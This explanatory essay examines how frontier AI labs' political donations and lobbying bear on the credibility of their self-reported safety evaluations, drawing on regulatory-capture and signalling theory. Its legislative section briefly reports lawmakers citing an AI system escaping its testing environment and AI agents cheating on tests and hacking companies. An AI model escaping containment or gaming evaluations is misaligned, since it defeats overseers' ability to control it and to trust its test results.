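# How frontier AI labs' political activity affects the credibility of their safety claims

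## What frontier labs claim about safety and what they pay for in politics

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Regulators and the public learn how dangerous the models are largely from tests that these companies run on their own products. Some of the companies, and some of the people who lead and finance them, also spend heavily to influence how governments regulate AI, with some of the money supporting stricter rules and some opposing them.

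A company that pays for advocacy has a stake in what people believe about AI risk, and its safety reports help shape those beliefs. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. How far such suspicion should extend depends on what a developer has claimed and who funded the advocacy, but public debate tends to be vague about both.

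### How a test becomes a public claim

A self-reported evaluation is a test of a model that the model's developer designs, runs and publishes. The developer decides which dangers to look for, such as help with making biological weapons or skill at breaking into computer networks, and picks or builds the tests. It also decides which version of the model to examine, how many attempts to allow and which tools the model may use. It then compares the scores with a threshold, which in most cases it set itself in a policy document usually called a safety framework. Finally, its staff decide what to publish.

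The results appear in two main kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, capabilities and safeguards. A risk report periodically assesses the overall risk from a developer's models with safeguards in place, and may cover models that only the company's staff use. The risk report depends more on judgement, because its conclusion rests on both test scores and an argument about how well the safeguards work.

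A developer can change a test result substantially without reporting anything false. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network on one attempt in ten. If the developer allows a single attempt, the success rate is 10%. If it allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the danger threshold is 50%, the same model falls below it with one attempt and above it with ten. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell which procedure the developer chose, so a careful reader will check the number of attempts before the score.

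California has made part of this practice a legal duty. Since 1 January 2026, the state law SB 53 has required large AI companies to report their safety standards and catastrophic risks, as Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) explains. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it lets developers choose their own tests, so either procedure in the example above would probably satisfy it if the developer described what it did.

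Lawmakers cite incidents from these tests to argue for new laws. When six House members introduced a federal bill on frontier models in July 2026, one of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026), she presented this as the kind of incident that companies should not be able to keep private. In September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI made a similar case in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which cites reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies.

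### Three kinds of claim

A developer's political interests affect the credibility of some of its statements about safety more than others. A danger claim is a statement that AI, or a particular model, can cause serious harm. A safety claim is a developer's statement that its own model or safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. A comparison is a developer's statement about how it differs from its competitors, such as that it tests more thoroughly than they do.

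A single document can make all of these claims. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a political donation and gave its reasons. It made a danger claim when it wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and that in the wrong hands such models could threaten hospitals and the energy grid. It also wrote that it had released the model only to a limited set of cyber defenders so that they could fix the flaws before anyone exploited them, which amounts to a safety claim about its own conduct. Finally, it described its policy framework as the strongest proposal from any lab or policymaker so far. This compares proposals rather than models, but it also serves to place the company ahead of its rivals.

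A lab that wants regulation has a motive to exaggerate the dangers of AI, because they strengthen the case for legislation. It also has a motive to exaggerate how much more careful it is than its competitors, because that suggests they are the ones who need regulating and that it would be a good adviser on the law. But it has a motive to understate the risk from its own models, because admitting that its safeguards were inadequate would invite action against it and alarm its customers. A pro-regulation lab may therefore overstate, in the same document, both what its model can do and how well it has the model under control. A reader who discounts every claim in the document equally will misjudge at least one of them.

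A lab that opposes rules has a simpler incentive. It benefits when every danger looks small, including the danger from its rivals' models, because an alarming test result for a rival's model is an argument for a law that would bind both companies.

Any lab that sells a model gains when buyers believe it is safe, whether the lab funds support for AI rules or opposition to them. Political spending adds to that motive but doesn't create it. Politics should make the most difference to claims that a model is dangerous, because those claims strengthen the case for rules, which some labs support and others oppose. If a lab that funds opposition to rules still reports a serious danger, political interest is a poor explanation for the report. Commercial interest might still explain some of it, since customers will pay for a model that can find thousands of software flaws.

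### Whose money, and for what

Two kinds of American organisation handle most of the political money. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. It may not coordinate that spending with candidates, and it reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(4) is a non-profit that may engage in politics and does not have to name its donors.

Anthropic gave $20 million of corporate money in February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* lists three super PACs tied to the group: Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes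 the first gift as money for candidates. But Anthropic says it made both donations only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action cannot use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

The restriction on Anthropic's money does less than it seems to, because money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for the advertisements about policy, unrestricted gifts that might have paid for them become available for elections. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it from Anthropic. In the second quarter it passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It could easily have covered that sum with other donors' gifts and kept its promise to Anthropic. The size of the effect depends on how much the group would have spent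 on public education without Anthropic's money, which outsiders cannot observe. The group does not disclose its donors, and Anthropic's share is known only because Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic also lobbies directly. It spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found that the company had spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic again outspent OpenAI, though the largest technology companies spent more than either.

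Executives and employees gave their own money, and their gifts carry no such restriction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First, one fortieth of what the company gave. Public First raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff, and passed $3.3 million on to Jobs and Democracy PAC. So money from Anthropic's leadership did go into elections, even though the company's own money did not, at least directly.

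Leading the Future, a super PAC network on the other side, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna among the network's largest donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) lists the firm itself, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI software company Perplexity as donors, and puts the network's total at $125 million by the end of 2025.

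OpenAI as a company does not appear among the donors in either account, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the network as financed by OpenAI's president and investors. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, also connects the network with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

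Meta, which publishes its own models, also funds election campaigning directly, through committees it set up itself rather than through an executive or non-profit. The LessWrong survey lists two from August and September 2025, Meta California and American Technology Excellence, both focused on state politics. Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) quotes two state legislators, a Democrat from Vermont and a Republican from Utah, who saw the surge of money as a sign that AI companies increasingly regard state regulation as a threat.

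These sources of money differ in how closely they are tied to the people who write safety reports. Amodei and Brockman help run companies that publish system cards, so their political aims are almost as relevant to the credibility of those cards as a corporate donation would be. An investor gains if regulators believe a reassuring report but does not normally choose the tests. Employees' donations are the weakest evidence of company policy and sometimes contradict it. Staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First, so some OpenAI employees were funding the rival of the network that their own president finances.

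### The Bores contest and the November elections

The two networks spent on opposite sides of the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assembly member and co-author of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, working from federal records, counts $21.3 million for both networks together, somewhat less than the sum of Stan's figures. That is still about 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, the result is weak evidence that voters had turned against it.

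The contest also shows that the two networks disagree about how strict a rule should be and which government should write it, so "for regulation" and "against regulation" describe them poorly. Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future then supported the final law but kept opposing Bores, who had pushed for the stricter version. Public First Action has fought attempts to override state laws, but its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that federal law could properly displace them if Congress adopted a comprehensive approach.

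In the November 2026 general election, most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent the largest amount on a single candidate, $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, according to the writer Molly White's tracker. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

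Both networks can cite better numbers than these. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. But Sledge found shortly before the November vote that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. White (2026) concludes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs won where their candidates were bound to win, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. The win rate matters little for the credibility of safety reports, because a donor's choice of candidates shows what rules the donor wants, whether or not those candidates win.

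### The main bills and where the labs stand

Four measures come up repeatedly in disputes about the labs' sincerity. All four apply only to the largest developers, though the cut-offs vary by bill.

- California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut a model down; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
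- California's SB 53, the law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish the safety protocols for their frontier models.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, requires safety protocols against worst-case harms and reports to the state when serious incidents occur.
- The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would require published safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and would set one national standard in place of state rules on the same subjects.

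The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. By late November, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office had not announced the act's passage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the FRONTIER Act would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

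The labs have differed most openly on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. According to the LessWrong survey, OpenAI, Meta and Google supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws in August 2025. The Senate had already rejected one such moratorium by 99 votes to 1, as Amodei noted in a statement on Anthropic's policy. Anthropic would also prefer a single national standard. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that federal law was the better place to address frontier safety but that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. According to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026), the company asked Congress in June 2026 not to block state rules without passing a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risk, and called for mandatory independent tests of the most powerful models.

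In September 2026 Lehane said that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that the company had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published within a week of the bill's introduction, includes praise from policy institutes, advocacy groups and organisations that work on auditing, but none from a frontier lab. The table gives four developers' positions as of early December 2026. At xAI, Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047.

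| Developer | SB 1047 | State laws since 2025 | Federal law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed SB 53; supported the RAISE Act as signed | Would accept preemption only in exchange for a strong federal standard; has circulated a draft bill of its own |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Supported a moratorium on state laws in August 2025; supported the RAISE Act as signed | Supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits |
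| Google | Opposed | Supported the moratorium | Its lobbyists have favoured preemption |
| Meta | Opposed | Supported the moratorium | Its lobbyists have favoured preemption |

A company's public position can differ from what it asks for in private. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the part of the European Union's AI Act that concerned them, while apparently avoiding public opposition to it. Companies also act through trade associations, which can take a harder line than a member would under its own name. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that in November 2025 two industry groups, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, were pressing New York Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the RAISE Act.

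Membership of such a group is therefore some evidence about a company's aims, and so is leaving one. Anthropic left ITI, a large Washington technology association, in September 2026 because ITI had urged Congress to drop three export-control bills that Anthropic supports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presents the departure as a break with much of the industry. It set Anthropic apart from its peers, but the bills would directly burden companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, and the Chinese developers who want to buy them, while placing hardly any direct burden on Anthropic.

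## The view that safety advocacy is a bid to burden competitors

Anthropic's support for export controls fits an old suspicion that companies sometimes ask for a rule because it will hurt their competitors more than it hurts them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry's efforts turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Critics who see AI safety advocacy this way regard the labs' warnings as part of a sales effort and trust them about as much as they trust other sales material.

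### Why an industry would ask for rules

In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation*, the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He described something like a market, in which industries demand favours that only a state can grant and political parties supply them. Many economists of the time assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly.

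A state can give an industry money, keep out rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought control over entry was especially attractive, and used American limits on oil imports to explain why. The limits cost the country $5 billion or more a year, while a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry. But refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every company that entered the business.

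He found a cruder case in trucking. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states in the early 1930s, weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances (which trucks did less well) and where roads were better. These factors together explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The evidence is suggestive, but a legislator who cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads.

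The supply side explains why voters put up with this. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $2 a year and gives the $200 million to four companies. No household will spend an afternoon studying a $2 rule, but each company could spend millions to keep its $50 million. Parties need votes and money, and the companies can help with both. A politician who refuses them gets little thanks from the households and may face a well-funded opponent at the next election. Stigler also conjectured that concentrated industries can put more money into campaigns for favorable rules, because they have fewer companies that might leave others to pay. Frontier AI is highly concentrated, with only a handful of American companies.

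Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, doubted that one interest would take everything. In the model that Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, built from Stigler's argument, a regulator tries to maximise a political majority M:

M = nf − (N − n)h

The more a rule transfers from losers to winners, the more likely winners are to support the regulator and losers are to oppose it. The regulator therefore stops increasing the transfer when a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. That point comes before the industry's income reaches its maximum, because near the maximum a further increase brings the industry almost nothing but still angers the losers. So even a favoured industry gets less than a well-run private cartel would have taken. Regulators can also gain support by giving something to some of the losers and by taxing some of the winners.

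Peltzman's result makes regulatory capture harder to identify. A rule may impose real costs on the company that asked for it and still benefit that company overall. Also, if most rules divide benefits among several groups, a critic can find a company that gains from almost any of them.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected businesses to welcome his efforts to remove costly ones, but some feared he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) explained this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut down their legal competitors for the day. He thought such alliances worked best where the public had a serious concern and the "solution"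 also moved money to a particular group.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the image of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in a June 2023 essay. R Street, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which leaves companies that would profit from the rules as the bootleggers. Anthropic is unusual because it could be both, since it warns about the dangers of AI and also sells it. Some critics doubt that other safety advocates are independent of the company. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that Anthropic's allies back organisations that publish warnings about AI. These allies might share the company's convictions, its financial interests or both, so their backing alone does not show why the groups issue warnings.

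Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists explains how a rule gets enough support to pass, but it does not address whether the danger behind the rule is real. Alcohol, for example, harmed people whether or not bootleggers profited from the Sunday laws that restricted its sale.

### The charge against the labs

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits, and said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Stigler's theory of regulation gives reason to be especially suspicious of licences, because a licence is permission to compete, and a company that already has a leading model and a team of lawyers can expect to be among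 the first to get one.

That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and now runs a fund that starts AI companies, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. In 2025 he made a similar charge about Anthropic's report that its model had been used in a cyber-espionage campaign.

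Two weeks after California enacted SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying on X to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

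Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers saw Anthropic's safety campaign as a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. The article also quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

Commentators have proposed different commercial motives. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues from the right that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its share of an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest from the left that the rate at which Anthropic and OpenAI spend money could be the real reason for talk of a slowdown. This second motive doesn't depend on burdening competitors, because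 a slowdown might suit a company with enormous bills even if it did no harm to smaller rivals.

The charge that safety advocacy is a bid to burden competitors comes closest to ordinary competition law in the dispute over a joint slowdown. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An antitrust suit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) alleges that four labs had already coordinated to slow down, possibly harming paying subscribers.

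A cartel would want the leading sellers to agree to hold back better products. Companies sincerely worried about safety would want the same agreement, because any one of them that slowed down alone would lose ground to the rest. The request for an antitrust exemption is therefore weak evidence of which motive the companies have.

Lawmakers know less about AI than the companies do, so they ask the companies for advice. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that dominant firms then recommend standards based on their own practices, which competitors with fewer resources or different designs struggle to meet. His main case is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had threatened to put strict privacy rules to a popular vote, and legislators hurried to pass their own bill, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The industry tried to shape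 the bill rather than block it, and the state later estimated that small firms would probably bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson does not accuse anyone of bad faith and accepts that the law expanded users' rights.

SB 53 resembles this pattern in one respect, since Anthropic and several of its largest rivals already published safety protocols before the law required them. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that the whole field has enormous potential for capture, and that captured safety rules could entrench the leading firms and put unjust barriers in front of smaller ones. He also criticizes several proposals for preventing capture. The vulnerability he describes is a good reason to design a law carefully, but it doesn't show whether a particular law has been captured.

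### What a useful fear does to a warning

Concern about regulatory capture leads easily to doubt about a lab's safety claims. If fear of AI brings a lab favourable rules, the lab has a reason to issue warnings whether or not they are true, and a warning it would have issued either way is not evidence of danger.

A lab's commercial interest in issuing warnings could make them much less informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and that the lab would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were. If the lab would also issue a warning 10% of the time when the model was not dangerous, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 69%. If commercial interest raises that false-alarm rate to 80%, the same warning should raise the estimate to about 22%.

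Even in the second case, the estimate does not fall below 20%, because a worthless warning gives the reader no reason to change it. The labs' motives are therefore not evidence that AI is safe. Readers still have to judge the danger from other evidence, such as work by researchers whom the labs do not pay.

The argument also depends on false alarms being profitable overall, which is uncertain. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*. According to Li (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, Moreno saw a contradiction in inviting Americans to share in the company's growth while warning that its technology might end in human extinction. The contradiction he alleged counts somewhat in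 Anthropic's favour, because talk of extinction could put off investors and customers. A company that cared only about money would have to weigh that loss against whatever it hoped to gain from regulation, and nobody has published a convincing estimate of the loss or the gain.

### How much of the charge critics have proved

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars, think that people diagnose capture far too easily. In their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) compare the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The police should certainly look at the son, but the quarrel would not convict him. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone concludes that an industry has captured a policy:

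- an account of the public interest that is open to challenge and could turn out to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift.

This standard is hard to meet. The closest American case may be the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by 1971 had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Even there, Carpenter and Moss find proof of the industry's role elusive. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases of capture, but think false diagnoses are currently the more common mistake.

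Critics of the labs have partly met the first requirement. Dickinson has an account of the public interest that is developed enough for others to dispute and test against cases. In it, courts apply general laws on harm, fraud and contract to new technology, and legislators mostly leave it alone. Sacks, in his complaint about start-ups, identifies a burden of regulation but no benefit to weigh against it. To show that SB 53 works against the public, a critic would have to say how much catastrophic risk it removes, if any, and why that is worth less than the cost of compliance.

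The evidence of a harmful shift is weaker. Congress never created the licensing agency Altman proposed, so his proposal did not lead to regulatory capture. California and New York did pass laws, but these shifted policy away from the public interest only if the public would have been better off without them or with different ones. Sacks wrote eleven weeks before SB 53 took effect, so any harm from that law was still a prediction. A pro-regulation lab such as Anthropic profits from such laws only if they cost its competitors more than they cost the lab, which is a separate question.

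Critics have good evidence that Anthropic has paid for advocacy and lobbied for the laws it wanted. Amodei has written that the company proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller firms. After someone leaked Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's explanation that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas in legislative form. But ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, warns against confusing lobbying with influence. A company can lobby hard for a law that legislators would have passed anyway.

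The largest gap in the critics' case is evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. The critics can point to a motive, but Carpenter and Moss expressly refuse to accept motive as a substitute for evidence of intent. The companies' leaders may believe what they say. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the election spending partly to competing visions of the future.

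The leaked bill is the best record of what Anthropic would write into law, and it doesn't fit well with the charge that the company advocates safety rules to burden competitors. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company suddenly on the defensive, but Hashim complained that the bill was too weak. Li reports that two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, cited press reports that the White House had dropped a plan for mandatory testing after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. If those press reports are right, Anthropic resisted a rule that would have burdened its rivals as well. That could still be regulatory capture of the kind that leaves rules weak or absent, which was the main worry of the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024).

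Proof that an industry had captured a rule would not automatically justify repealing it. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, the industry has made the rule worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. In a later chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter conclude that there is no longer compelling evidence for the older view that powerful companies inevitably buy barriers to entry.

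Showing that Anthropic captured California's legislature requires all three kinds of evidence, but a reader of safety reports needs only a plausible motive to rely less on Anthropic's word, and the critics have supplied one. Their case supports discounting warnings that rest on the company's word alone, but not the stronger claim that the company invented the danger.

### The replies, and the interests of the accusers

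Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he defended the company's support for SB 53 for the same reasons it gave when endorsing the bill. He added that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, and compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that modest rules now could prevent the kind of restrictive reaction he believed nuclear power had faced. With this last argument, Clark conceded a commercial interest in regulation, but one that the whole industry would share.

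Amodei responded a week after Sacks's post, pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law applied to Anthropic but not to the start-ups that Sacks said it was hurting. Amodei added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers and that damaging them would make no sense.

The exemption is strong evidence against the charge that SB 53 keeps out small companies. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture in general, because politicians often favour small firms even in rules that an industry wants. Under the oil import limits, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

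Amodei's point about customers is weaker. Stigler observed that butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine, which competes with butter, and encourage bread, which people eat with it. Anthropic similarly has good reason to want start-ups that build products on Claude to succeed, but it competes with the developers of other models, including free ones that its customers might use instead. Amodei's reply addresses those competitors only if their revenue is below the threshold.

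Many of the accusers also have money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. He dismissed the story. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, is a major donor to Leading the Future. Ng's fund creates companies that benefit from cheap open models. LeCun worked for Meta when he made his accusation. Meta gave its models away and might have needed a licence for the larger ones under Altman's plan.

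The argument about useful fear also applies to investors who gain from light regulation. They have a reason to accuse the labs of fear-mongering whether or not it is true, so the accusation is weak evidence on its own. The academics Metcalf and Dickinson make the general argument more carefully, and their version does not depend on whether Anthropic is sincere.

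## The view that paying for rules that bind oneself earns belief

A lab's defenders can accept that its warnings are weak evidence on their own and point to what the lab gives up. In their view, a company that only wanted to sell software would not pay for campaigns to regulate itself, and certainly would not continue after the government took offence. The argument depends on two ideas from economics, one about why words are weak evidence and the other about when an expensive act is stronger.

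### Why words alone carry little

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that a listener can learn something from the cheap talk of a speaker who knows more but wants something different, but learns less as their interests move apart.

Their best-known example fits a lab advising an official. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the lab knows the figure. The official wants a response that matches the danger, while the lab wants one 0.1 stronger. If the official believed the lab's figures, the lab would add 0.1 to each, so the official can't simply believe them.

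At best, the lab can credibly report only whether the danger is below 0.3 ("low") or above it ("high"). The official then assumes the danger is in the middle of the reported range, at 0.15 or 0.65. A lab that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it does equally well with either message. At any other level of danger, the lab does better by sending the true message.

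"High" therefore covers seven tenths of the scale, and the official learns rather little from it. A lab that opposes rules and wants a response 0.1 weaker than the official does has the reverse problem, because its "low" covers everything below 0.7. Once the gap reaches 0.25 in either direction, the official can learn nothing from what the lab says. These results assume that nobody can check the lab's claims and that it faces no penalty for saying something false.

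### When an expensive act is informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) shows how an action can be convincing when a claim would not be. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less productive one is worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. They pay 2 to anyone with a diploma and 1 to anyone without. If earning a diploma takes effort equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for the productive worker and 1.5 for the less productive one, only the productive worker gains by earning it. Employers can then identify productive workers by their diplomas, even if the workers learned nothing useful. If the effort were equivalent to only 0.4 and 0.8, both would earn diplomas, and employers could not use them to tell the workers apart.

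An act can separate sincere labs from insincere ones only if it is worthwhile for the sincere and not for the insincere. High expense does not guarantee this, because a $20 million donation costs a lab the same whether it fears AI or only pretends to. Spence's diploma separates workers because more able workers can earn it more easily, but the donation can separate labs only if the sincere lab gets more in return.

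A sincere lab might well gain more from a rule than an insincere one, because it values the safety the rule would bring as well as any commercial advantage. *Lobbying and Asymmetric Information*, by Jan Potters and Frans van Winden (1992), models lobbying on a similar idea. An interest group knows something that a policymaker does not. The group may want the same policy whatever the facts are, but gain more from it when the facts justify it. If lobbying costs less than the group would gain from a justified policy, but more than it would gain from an unjustified one, the group lobbies only when the policy is justified. The policymaker can then infer from the spending that the policy is justified.

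When lobbying costs too little to meet that condition, the group sometimes bluffs and the policymaker only sometimes gives way. Suppose a lab would gain $400 million from an unjustified rule and lobbying for it costs $40 million. In the model, the policymaker should give way about one time in ten, because at a higher rate the lab would profit from bluffing every time.

### *Decoding Intentions* and the OpenAI board

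The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in October 2023. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, advises policymakers on how to judge what governments and AI companies intend. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. An insincere company expects to back down, so it should also expect to pay more. The paper describes four kinds:

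- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with a commitment to let others keep verifying an AI system.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

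Scholars of international relations had used such categories to explain how states make threats and promises believable. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that war can result when states cannot send credible signals.

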